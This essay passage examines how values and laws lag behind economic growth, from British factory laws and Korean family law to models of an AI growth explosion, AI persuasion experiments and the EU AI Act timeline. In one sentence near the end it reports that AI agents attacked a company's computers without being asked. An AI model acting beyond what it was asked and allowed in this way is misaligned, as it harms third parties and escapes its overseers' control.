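Inglehart, and Ogburn in his early work, assumed that material conditions usually change first. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, tested this with surveys from 109 countries. They combined the answers into scores, including one for secularisation (how little religion matters to people) and one for tolerance of things such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

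The surveys dated only from 1990 to 2014, so the researchers scored each decade using the answers of people born in it. They then checked whether a country's income per head predicted its secularisation ten, twenty or thirty years later, after allowing for how secular it already was, and whether secularisation predicted later income in the same way.

Ruck and colleagues found that secularisation predicted later income, but not the reverse. A country that was one standard deviation more secular was about 1,000 dollars per head richer after ten years than its earlier income would suggest, and 5,000 dollars richer after thirty, in 1990 prices. Tolerance was a better predictor, and once they included it, secularisation no longer predicted income. University enrolment also predicted later income but not later secularisation.

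The researchers concluded that economic growth did not cause secularisation in the past. Their data don't quite support such a firm conclusion, because the researchers dated values by when people were born. In 1950, people born in the 1950s were babies or not yet alive, and nearly all adults had grown up earlier. The result held when the researchers dated each generation's values ten or twenty years later. But their scores still follow each new generation, while the values of a whole society change decades later, as older people die.

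People may also become more religious as they age, which could make older respondents look like members of a more religious generation. Ruck and colleagues checked whether the differences between generations stayed the same from one survey to the next, and found no sign of change in 91 per cent of the countries they tested. But a steady effect of ageing would also leave those differences unchanged, so the test can't rule it out.

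They grant that something else may have caused both changes, with religion responding sooner. They doubt it was technology, because they find it hard to imagine religion responding to technology faster than output does. But radio or city life could have changed what young people believed well before it added much to national income.

The study is still a serious problem for the claim that values always follow the economy. At least for religion and tolerance, a slow change in values may not be a delayed response to growth. Some values may help an economy grow, as the habit of keeping time did in Britain, while others change in response to growth's effects on people. Factory laws clearly belong to the second group, because Parliament passed them in reaction to existing mills.

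### Countries that industrialised late

South Korea from the early 1960s and China from 1978 doubled their output every seven to ten years for decades. They are the best available test of whether faster growth makes values change faster. Britain's early industrial economy grew by about 80 per cent over forty years, while an economy growing at 8 per cent a year expands more than twentyfold in the same time.

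These countries passed some laws much sooner. South Korea began compulsory accident insurance for workers in 1964, two years after the start of its first five-year economic plan, whereas American states had taken about half a century to pass similar laws. The insurance covered only the largest firms at first and did not reach the smallest until 2000. China passed a national labour law in 1994, 16 years after its market reforms began. The law set an eight-hour day and a minimum working age of 16.

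Latecomers could do this because they could learn from countries that had already industrialised. British legislators had learned by trial and error that a factory law achieved little without inspectors, and countries that industrialised later could read about it. The first society to enter a new growth mode has no earlier example to follow.

But copying a law does not make people follow it. South Korea passed its Labour Standards Act in 1953, before the country had much industry, and employers widely ignored it. In 1970 Chun Tae-il, a young garment worker in Seoul, burned himself to death to demand that the government enforce the Act.

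Family law changed much more slowly. South Korea's civil code made a man the legal head of each family, and the state registered his wife and children under his name. Women's groups had opposed this since the 1950s, but the system lasted until 2008, 46 years after the first five-year plan. South Korea had one of the fastest-growing economies in history, yet this adjustment took about as long as accident compensation had taken in the United States. The Korean economy doubled about twice as many times during the adjustment as the American economy had, because it grew so much faster.

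Family size fell more than three times as fast per year in South Korea as in England and Wales, but somewhat more slowly per doubling of the economy. In England and Wales, the average number of children per woman fell from about five in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s, while the economy doubled once or a little more. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and about two by 1983, after two and a half doublings. The Korean government also ran a large birth-control campaign, so growth alone does not explain the speed.

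In 1994 Inglehart and Paul Abramson reported that, in the World Values Survey of 1990 and 1991, the values of the young and the old differed greatly in countries where income per head had grown quickly, and hardly at all where it had not. The socialisation hypothesis predicts this, since the young in a fast-growing country grow up far richer than their grandparents did.

Wider gaps in opinion between young and old make cohort replacement change values faster, but only up to a point. With adult lives of sixty years, replacement can shift opinion by at most 1.7 percentage points a year, or 15 points per doubling if output doubles every nine years. In early industrial Britain, a shift of only half a point a year would have added up to more than 23 points per doubling. If values change only through cohort replacement, they fall further behind the economy in a country growing at Korean speed than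 they did in Britain, however much its young people differ from their elders.

Koreans' values sometimes changed faster than generational replacement alone allows. In Statistics Korea's social survey, the share of people who thought that families alone should look after ageing parents fell from about 71 per cent in 2002 to about 27 per cent in 2018, or nearly three points a year, so many adults must have changed their minds. Most of the others came to think that families and the state should share the task. Economic growth had slowed to about 4 per cent a year by then, so the change looks more like catching up after the boom than keeping pace with it.

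The South Korean sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls this experience compressed modernity. In his account, changes that took centuries in Europe reached South Korea within decades, and new ways of life joined old ones without replacing them. A single family may combine a Confucian duty to ancestors, a plan to get the children ahead through education, a belief in marriage for love and a wish for personal independence, each suited to a different period of the country's history. Chang argues that many Koreans marry late or have few children because they take family duties so seriously that they want fewer of them, not because they have stopped believing in the family. If so, the fall in births is partly a way of coping with old values, and those values have changed less than the fall suggests.

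Fast growth has not made values the same everywhere. The World Values Survey asked people in 76 countries 40 questions about values at various times between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the questions. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified, and grew by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. On the questions where countries moved apart most, people in rich Western countries became more tolerant, while the averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed.

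Hong Kong and Canada are useful to compare because income per head in both roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about 25,000 to about 50,000 dollars before allowing for inflation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average Canadian answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew by half. But the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong, while it fell slightly in Canada.

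The mix of countries surveyed changed over time, but the divergence between the 1990s and the 2000s also appears in 33 countries surveyed in every decade, with no clear increase afterwards. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, so wealth seems to matter. The divergence could mean that Asian values have not yet caught up with Asian economies. It could also mean that more than one set of values fits a rich economy, in which case there may be no gap to close. The surveys can't settle this, because they record what people value, not how well those values work.

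The wait in years has probably shortened since farming began. The number of economic doublings it took has varied, even within South Korea, where the first accident insurance took much less than one and the reform of family law about five. Several industrial lags were close to two doublings, which is also roughly the upper limit for early farmers, but that limit is very loose, so the match is weak evidence of a general rule. The wait depended more on whether people could copy a solution, and on how deeply the old custom was part of family life, than on how fast output grew.

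The doublings in this table assume steady growth at rounded annual rates: 1.5 per cent for Britain, 3.5 for the United States, 4.7 for Western Europe, 8 for South Korea and 9.5 for China.

| Adjustment | Start and end | Years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: from the first mill to the ten-hour day | 1771 to 1847 | 76 | 1.6 |
| Britain: child labour law with inspectors | 1771 or 1802 to 1833 | 31 to 62 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
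| Britain: wages begin to catch up with output (doubtful as a cultural lag) | 1780 to 1840 | 60 | 1.3 |
| United States: compensation for accidents at work | 1850–70 to 1915 | 45 to 65 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| United States: married women's paid work | 1880 or 1930 to 1990 | 60 to 110 | 3 to 5.5 |
| Western Europe: priorities formed in youth | Average delay in Inglehart's theory | About 33 | 2.2 |
| China: national limits on working hours | 1978 to 1994 | 16 | 2.1 |
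| South Korea: accident insurance | 1962 to 1964 (largest firms) or 2000 (smallest) | 2 to 38 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| South Korea: end of the male family head | 1962 to 2008 | 46 | 5.1 |

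## What happens to the lag when output doubles within months?

South Korea's economy doubled about five times between its first five-year plan and the reform that abolished the position of male family head. If output doubled every month, it would double more than 500 times over the same number of years, and growth could not continue for that long. A simple model helps show how far values would fall behind, although it is too crude for prediction.

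### A lag counted in doublings

Suppose that each doubling of output moves the values that fit the economy by one step. A step is however much change in values one doubling calls for. Actual values move towards the fitting ones, and they move faster when the gap is larger. Let T be the doubling time and τ the adjustment time, in which values close about 63 per cent of a gap. The gap G, counted in steps, then changes at the rate

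dG/dt = 1/T − G/τ

The economy widens the gap by 1/T steps a year, and people close it by G/τ steps a year. The two rates cancel when G equals τ/T. From then on, values trail the economy by a constant gap, the steady lag.

Nobody has measured τ for a whole society. Thirty years is a reasonable guess, since it is about one generation and close to the 33 years that Inglehart's theory implies.

| Economy | Doubling time (T) | Steady lag when τ is 30 years |
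|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 0.03 doublings |
| Industry | 15 years | 2 doublings |
| Machines that build machines | 1 year | 30 doublings |
| A very fast AI growth mode | 1 month | 360 doublings |

The lag is thirty years in every row, so people always hold the values that suited the economy of thirty years earlier. For farmers, that economy was about 2 per cent smaller, so the delay hardly mattered. Even if farmers took 500 years to adjust, their lag would be only about half a doubling. In an industrial country, that economy was a quarter of the size, which makes the lag two doublings. Several of the industrial cases show a similar lag, but this is weak support for the model because the guess of thirty years already reflects what happened in industrial countries.

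The figure of 360 is misleading. The gap can't be larger than the number of doublings that have taken place, and it approaches the steady lag slowly. If values fit perfectly at the start, the gap after t years is

G(t) = (τ/T)(1 − e^(−t/τ))

With τ at 30, the gap takes thirty years to reach 63 per cent of the steady lag and about ninety years to reach 95 per cent. If output doubled every month for those ninety years, it would grow by a factor with 326 digits.

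A growth mode might be much shorter. In Hanson's preferred fit, the foragers' economy doubled 8.9 times before farming overtook it, and the farmers' economy doubled 7.6 times before industry did. If a mode with monthly doublings lasted for eight of them, it would end in eight months. In that time, values would move about 0.09 of one step while the economy moved eight, so the gap would be almost as large as if nobody had changed. If growth then stopped, half of the remaining gap would close in about 21 years, and less than one step would remain after 62. The growth mode would end before most people had begun to respond, and values could reach equilibrium only afterward.

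Over a short period of growth, values cover about n²T/(2τ) steps in n doublings. If people adjusted ten times faster, with τ at three years, their values would still cover less than one step in eight monthly doublings.

### How long fast growth could last

Two earlier economies are weak evidence for how long a growth mode lasts. By Hanson's count, the industrial economy had doubled more than nine times by 2000. If it had lasted only as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also considered a slower and longer case, with twenty doublings of two years each, which would still last only forty years. He thought the economy would very likely reach fundamental limits within a few decades.

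The laws of physics limit how long growth can last. Hanson (2009) argued in *Limits to growth* that present growth rates can't last another ten thousand years. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he calculated that doubling every 15 years for that long would multiply output by 10^200, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to faster growth in *This Can't Go On*. He thinks it very unlikely that each atom in the galaxy could support several economies the size of today's world economy. On this reasoning, output could double yearly for at most about 250 years, or monthly for at most about 20.

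Twenty years is generous, because nobody could bring matter from more than twenty light years away in that time. Energy might run short much sooner. People now use about 18 terawatts. If energy use doubled whenever output did, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 13 doublings, or just over a year at one doubling a month. It would exceed the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings, or just under four years. An economy that used energy more efficiently could grow further.

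Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that some readers thought output could grow without using more material, because creativity could keep raising the quality of life. In a discussion of *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed that the atom argument appeals to people's intuitions but pointed out that this doesn't prove the limit exists. The objection is fair, since nobody has shown how much value a given amount of matter can hold. But it is less clear that such growth would keep creating a need for new values. A tenth doubling that consisted entirely of better virtual entertainment might change little about what people owe each other.

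Growth could also slow well before reaching a physical limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that many forecasts of explosive growth depend on the assumption that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, returns diminish and growth slows. For example, if doubling the machinery raised output by 87 per cent instead of 100, an economy that started out growing at 70 per cent a year, like the simple machine economy described earlier, would slow to 25 per cent after twelve doublings of its machinery. Growth would approach zero as the stock neared thirty doublings, though new inventions could postpone this.

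The table shows the gap when growth stops, again with τ at 30 years:

| Doubling time | How long growth lasts | Gap at the end, in steps | Further years until less than one step remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 doublings (8 months) | 7.9 | 62 |
| 1 month | 44 doublings (3.7 years) | 41 | 112 |
| 1 month | 240 doublings (20 years) | 175 | 155 |
| 1 year | 8 doublings (8 years) | 7.0 | 58 |
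| 1 year | 44 doublings (44 years) | 23 | 94 |
| 2 years | 20 doublings (40 years) | 11 | 72 |

It makes little difference whether eight doublings take eight months or eight years, because both are short compared with a generation. The number of doublings matters much more. The dispute over whether machines could double output in a year or in weeks therefore matters less for values than it seems, unless faster growth also continues for more doublings.

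The transition to a fast mode would also take some time. Hanson worked through an example in which the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks and the transition is as gradual, relative to the speeds involved, as the one from farming to industry. In this example, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson suggested the change would take less than five years. People would have some warning, but with τ at 30, they close only about 18 per cent of a gap in six years, and most of this gap would open near the end of the transition.

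The last column of the table probably understates recovery times for the largest gaps. In the model, values move almost six steps a year when the gap is 175 steps, whereas values in industrial countries have moved about one step every 15 years. If values could never move faster than one step in five years, recovery from eight monthly doublings would take 63 years instead of 62, but recovery from 240 would take about 1,200 years instead of 155. The recovery time after a long period of fast growth therefore depends on whether there is such a speed limit, and no society has changed fast enough to show where it might be.

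### Animals and plants that follow a moving optimum

Biologists have studied almost the same equation to find out whether species can keep up with a changing climate. Lynch and Lande analysed it in 1993, and Bürger and Lynch took it further two years later. At any time, some value of a trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs, gives the best chance of survival. This optimum moves by κ each generation. As Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, explain, natural selection closes a fraction s of the gap between the population's average and the optimum each generation, where

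s = V_G / (V_G + V_S)

V_G is the genetic variation in the trait, and V_S is larger when selection is weaker. The population eventually trails the optimum by a constant distance, κ/s. Like τ/T, this is a rate of change divided by the speed at which a gap closes.

The biological model adds something that the cultural one lacks, which is that a population can die out. The further it lags, the fewer of its offspring survive. If each individual has b offspring, the fastest change the population can bear is approximately

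κ_c = V_G √(2 ln b / V_S)

With V_G at 0.4, V_S at 10 and b at 2, in units where the non-genetic variance is 1, selection closes about 4 per cent of the gap each generation, and κ_c is about 0.15. If the optimum moves by 0.1 a generation, the population survives with a lag of 2.6. If it moves by 0.2, the lag keeps growing, and deaths outnumber births after about 35 generations. The population doesn't shrink until then, so someone who only counted it would see nothing wrong.

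Real populations seem able to bear only slow change. Biologists long used a rule of thumb that put the limit at about 10 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, where a standard deviation is the typical difference between an individual and the average. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Only about 5 per cent survived all 240,000 generations of steady change. Pagel and colleagues put the sustainable rate at 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation at most. They also warn that a population changing at a steady pace can appear to be keeping up while falling further behind.

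Likewise, a country that passes new laws every year may be adjusting to its economy or falling further behind it. One would have to know which values fit that economy to tell the difference.

If a society could bear a gap of at most G_max steps, it could survive endless growth only if the doubling time were longer than τ/G_max. With τ at 30 years and a limit of five steps, the doubling time would have to exceed six years. If output doubled every month, the gap would reach five steps in about five months. Nobody knows the actual limit, but it is presumably higher than 2.5 steps. The model gives about that gap for forty years of doubling every nine years, which is roughly South Korea's experience, and South Korea went through much hardship and protest but did not collapse.

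A critical speed matters less if growth soon stops. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, contrast gradual change with a single sudden shift. When the optimum keeps moving, a population must be able to replace itself at all times, because it never gets a chance to catch up. After a sudden shift to a new but stable optimum, it may shrink and then recover if the shift wasn't too large and the population was large enough to begin with. Eight doublings in eight months would be much more like a sudden shift. The outcome would then depend on how big the jump is and how well people get through the following decades, rather than on how fast growth was.

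### Where the comparison fails

In the genetic model, the average changes because some individuals leave more offspring than others. People can also change their minds, copy strangers or prepare a law in advance. The closest biological parallel is plasticity, an individual's ability to adjust to its surroundings without genetic change. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that plasticity reduces the genetic change needed to keep up with the environment, which raises the critical rate. Plasticity has limits, though. Great tits in one Dutch population lay earlier in warm springs, so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful, but researchers still predicted that mild climate change would bring these birds close to the fastest change they could sustain.

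Societies with outdated values also seldom die out. Hanson writes in *Our Big Oops* that "cultures hardly ever die anymore", because health, wealth and peace have weakened the pressures that once removed them. In biology, a population under weaker selection follows the optimum at a greater distance, because it responds strongly only when it is far behind. Similarly, if machines made almost everyone rich in a very fast-growing economy, bad customs could harm people less, leaving them less reason to give those customs up. The gap could then be large and last a long time without doing the damage that the biological model predicts.

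What happens to the lag depends on who gets the output. An animal far from the optimum always has fewer surviving offspring, but a person whose values no longer fit the economy might have a comfortable income or none at all, regardless of how fast total output grows.

People's reactions can affect how fast an economy grows, whereas birds' reactions to a warming climate don't affect the warming. If workers strike or voters stop new factories, growth slows and values get time to catch up, so the mismatch would partly limit itself. This effect might be weaker in an AI growth mode because the economy would need few human workers, though governments could still refuse permission to build.

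The simple biological model has only one optimum, but several sets of values might fit the same economy. *Adaptive dynamics of diverging fitness optima* examines populations with more than one optimum, each moving at its own speed. Its model in effect penalizes each optimum by an amount that rises with the square of its speed, so a population may follow a slower optimum even though a faster one would be better for anyone who could reach it. If this carries over to culture, people in a fast economy might settle on values that suit it only fairly well but seldom need revising. A rule such as "keep your promises" might outlast a detailed code of conduct for one kind of job.

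### If doublings don't each demand a step

People might adjust faster as the economy speeds up. In the Rogers model, more frequent change eventually leads people to rely less on tradition. *The experimental evolution of human culture* (2022) placed 4,800 participants in evolutionary simulations with a changing environment to test whether people's learning responds to change. Their social learning showed "some signs of adaptation". This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much τ would fall.

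Suppose τ falls with the square root of the doubling time. Going from a doubling every 15 years to one a month would make growth 180 times faster and adjustment about 13 times faster, so τ would drop from 30 years to a little over two. Values would still have moved only about one step after eight monthly doublings. The faster adjustment would help mainly after growth stopped, when the remaining gap would shrink to less than one step in about four years instead of 62.

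To keep the steady lag at two doublings, τ would have to fall to two months. Replacing one generation with another can't work that quickly, but a norm that people keep only because others do might change that fast, at least in principle. In the earlier example of such a norm, a committed quarter of the population led everyone else to abandon it after about 37 years, which is just under two doublings in an economy that doubles every twenty years. If the benefit of breaking the norm rose with each doubling rather than each year, the norm would collapse after just under two months in an economy that doubles monthly, as long as people could see what others were doing and react in time.

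Each doubling might also require less adjustment than the one before. The first robots to replace paid workers would upset ideas about work and income, but doubling their number might raise few new questions. Suppose that each doubling requires 80 per cent as much change as the last. Eight doublings then require about 4.2 steps, and even 240 require only five. Values would still be about four steps behind after eight monthly doublings, but further growth would hardly widen the gap.

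Counting one step per doubling could also understate the change, since early doublings might bring little except cheaper goods, while later ones might give small groups the means to build large armies of machines. Karnofsky expects that in a growth explosion AI systems might produce output "beyond what we humans could meaningfully track", so people might not know which adjustments they had missed.

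Perhaps values need to change only when the economy crosses certain thresholds, no matter how often output doubles. The American need for accident compensation arose when heavy industry and railways spread, and later doublings of output didn't create it again. An AI economy might have three such thresholds: most people can no longer earn a living by working, courts must decide who is responsible for what machines do, and governments no longer depend on taxes from wages. Values could then never fall more than three changes behind, whether output doubled eight times or 240.

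On this view, the order of events matters more than the growth rate. A threshold that depends on what machines can do, not how many there are, could come before fast growth begins. People might have to decide how to support those without wages while the factories that will build most of the robots are still under construction. If the first doubling is as slow as Binder expects, they would have more time to adapt before growth speeds up. With τ at 30 years, they would close about 15 per cent of an existing gap in five years, compared with about 2 per cent in eight months.

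## Could people, institutions and AI systems adjust faster?

An adjustment time of thirty years is a guess based on how quickly human generations replace one another. It could be too long, because the AI systems that speed up the economy can also explain it, draft laws for it and argue with people about it. If AI systems do most of the work, the rules they follow may matter as much as people's values, and developers can change those rules in less time than it takes to raise a child.

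AI can speed up the thinking and writing that adjustment requires. A legislator's staff could use it to draft a bill and summarize ten thousand public comments in an afternoon. Other parts of adjustment consist mostly of waiting. If output doubled every month, an 18-year childhood would contain 216 doublings and an American president's term would contain 48. Trust also takes time to build. People learn whether a pension fund keeps its promises by seeing it pay pensions for decades, and better advice can't give them that evidence sooner.

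### How long a chatbot's arguments last

If adults could change their minds in an afternoon, a society's values could change before a new generation grew up. The first strong sign that AI might help came from research on conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought nearly immune to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to talk them out of it. On the corrected figures of September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later.

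In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out why it works. Belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale in the first of two new studies, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, which used a newer model. After a conversation about an unrelated topic, it fell by only 1.4 points. The AI did about as well when participants knew it was trying to persuade them, and when its answers were half as long. A single tailored message had about four-fifths of the effect of a whole conversation. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

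Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the second study, 23 per cent of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. In the first study, the effect was somewhat smaller, at about 8 points, among people who called the theory very important to how they saw the world.

Evidence about a conspiracy theory usually already exists, and the AI only has to find it. No comparable facts establish which values would suit a new economy, so the experiments are better evidence about factual beliefs than about values.

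Political opinions are closer to values. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The most skilled human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

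AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

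Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60 per cent a month, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. The two results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people lose most of the effect early and keep a small part of it much longer.

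This roughly fits Kiley and Vaisey's work on settled views, in which most people surveyed returned to their old answers. Similarly, in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), conversations with an AI tutor corrected misconceptions better than a textbook at first, but much of that advantage had disappeared two months later.

Repetition might make up for the fading. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, which nobody has tested, 16 conversations totaling less than four hours would move someone by about 30 points. But few people outside a paid study would spend that long arguing about policy with an AI, and opposing campaigns could use the same systems to move people back.

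Only small studies have tested moral judgements directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. A chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Severe ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on average, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes remained two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

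The design makes these results hard to interpret. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4, close to the midpoint, so they would show little of this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out, but the study had so few participants that it needs to be repeated.

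The same software made some people stricter and others more lenient, depending on its instructions. So even if the result holds up, persuasion could shorten the adjustment time without bringing values any closer to what the economy requires, because someone would first have to know which values fit.

### Working out what to think

Deliberation, in which people compare reasons before deciding, might help a society find values that fit. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Members wrote their opinions on a public question, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the favourite, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators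 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

A system like this could let thousands of groups discuss a question in the same week, which would be hard to do with human mediators. It would help most where a good rule is available and people only need to agree on it. But the participants did not have to live under what they agreed on, and a new rule's faults often appear only after people have lived with it for years.

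AI might also make people more willing to reconsider their views in general, which would shorten many lags at once. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person trial of AI-mediated conversations meant to encourage intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The conversations raised it by 0.41 standard deviations compared with a control group, and the difference was just as large 14 days later. Two weeks is too short to show a lasting change in character, but it is promising that the effect had not faded.

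Other skills seem harder to pass on. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that people believed less misinformation after talking with an AI but gained no lasting ability to judge new claims for themselves. If that is typical, people could keep up with a fast economy only by continuing to ask AI systems what to think, and the result would depend on who controls those systems.

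### Minds that run a thousand times faster

Minds that run on computers could have more time to adjust between doublings, because they could think faster than humans. Hanson's growth modes are the main source for the idea of monthly doublings, and his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes a society whose members could keep up with them. Its members are emulated brains, or "ems", computer models of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to behave as those people would. Ems could do almost any job, and factories could produce them as fast as they could build computers. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson estimated that an economy of ems would double about once a month and that a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human.

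A typical em would live through a thousand months, or 83 years, of experience between one doubling and the next. Hanson rounds this up to a century. To the em, the economy would seem to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year, more slowly than Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. If ems needed thirty years of their own time to adjust, only 11 calendar days would pass. By the earlier formula, their values would lag the economy by about a third of a doubling, compared with two doublings for people in an industrial economy.

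Running an em faster costs more, so somebody has to choose its speed. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the usual speed would let ems complete a working life of at least a hundred subjective years before the economy doubled once, so their early training would still be useful when they retired. Ten doublings would then give them at least a thousand subjective years to change their culture.

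Ordinary humans would live through the same ten doublings in ten months. Hanson expects them to lose their jobs but live comfortably on the margins of em society. Their comfort would depend on ems continuing to respect human property, and ems could have spent several centuries of their own time rethinking their laws since the last human election. In this scenario, the population whose values fit the economy would not include the people alive today.

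Fast thinking also wouldn't let ems learn everything faster. A typical em would wait 83 subjective years for a cargo that takes a month to cross an ocean. Ems would be no better placed than humans to work out the right rules when those depend on how buildings age or forests grow back. Most ems would also be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, so their culture might start from a narrow range of outlooks.

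Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, doubted that ems would come before other kinds of AI. Hanson replied that ordinary AI was probably two to four centuries away. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and the typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. Recent progress makes that forecast look too long. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The arithmetic about ems may still apply to other digital minds that think quickly, if they learn from experience and pass on what they learn.

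Developers train present AI systems on a very large body of text, train them further to behave in particular ways, and replace them within months. A company that wanted its models to treat medical questions differently could often build the change into the next version, and every copy would then follow the new rule. This resembles cohort replacement, except that the older generation disappears in months rather than decades.

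But retraining a model doesn't settle which rule it should follow. The company or a government has to decide that, and they may be as slow as anyone else to see what a new economy requires. Training also doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

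Updating an AI system also doesn't change what people expect of each other. If a developer updates an AI agent that manages rentals for landlords, and it starts to treat late rent more leniently, tenants and landlords may still hold their old views about debt, and both may think the new treatment unfair. Quick retraining shows that one part of an economy can follow new rules almost immediately, but it is hardly evidence that the society around it has accepted them.

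### How far behind is the law?

Amodei compares lawmakers with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Ogburn would have asked for dates. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI in any major economy, has a well-documented history:

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
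| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, begin to apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most duties on high-risk uses | 64 |
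| December 2027 | New date for most of those duties | 80 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 88 |

The core of the EU's AI Act is its set of duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Companies must manage risks, keep records and let a person oversee the system. The Commission proposed postponing these duties in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The postponement took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, days before most of the duties would have begun.

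As with industrial accidents, the start of the lag is debatable. Amazon had given up an experimental recruiting tool by 2018 because it marked down applications from women. If Europe needed the duties by then, the lag will have lasted more than nine years by December 2027. Counting from the proposal, it will have lasted six years and eight months. Both are far shorter than the half-century Ogburn found for workmen's compensation. But he also required proof that the new law suits the new conditions better than the old one did, and there can be no such proof yet because no company has had to follow the duties.

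The technology also changed while lawmakers worked on the law. The original proposal treated AI mainly as a product with a set purpose and had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added these rules, which began to apply 33 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, companies were selling agents, which raise different questions about responsibility.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks AI progress by estimating the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later put the recent doubling time at a little over four months. The 80 months from the proposal to the main high-risk duties would contain 11 doublings at the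 slower pace and 20 at the faster. During the 16-month postponement alone, task length would grow between five and sixteen times at these rates.

At about 3 per cent a year, world output would grow by only a little over a fifth in the same 80 months. Europe's lag is therefore less than a third of an economic doubling, shorter than nearly all of the industrial lags. Which measure matters depends on how much of what AI can do has reached people's lives.

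Companies have so far used only part of what AI can do. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose in 2025, while the use of agents stayed below 10 per cent in almost every kind of work. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for 5.7 per cent of American working hours by August 2025. Before companies can use AI more fully, they have to connect the models to their own data, retrain staff and redesign jobs. Factory owners also took a long time to rearrange their buildings around electric motors.

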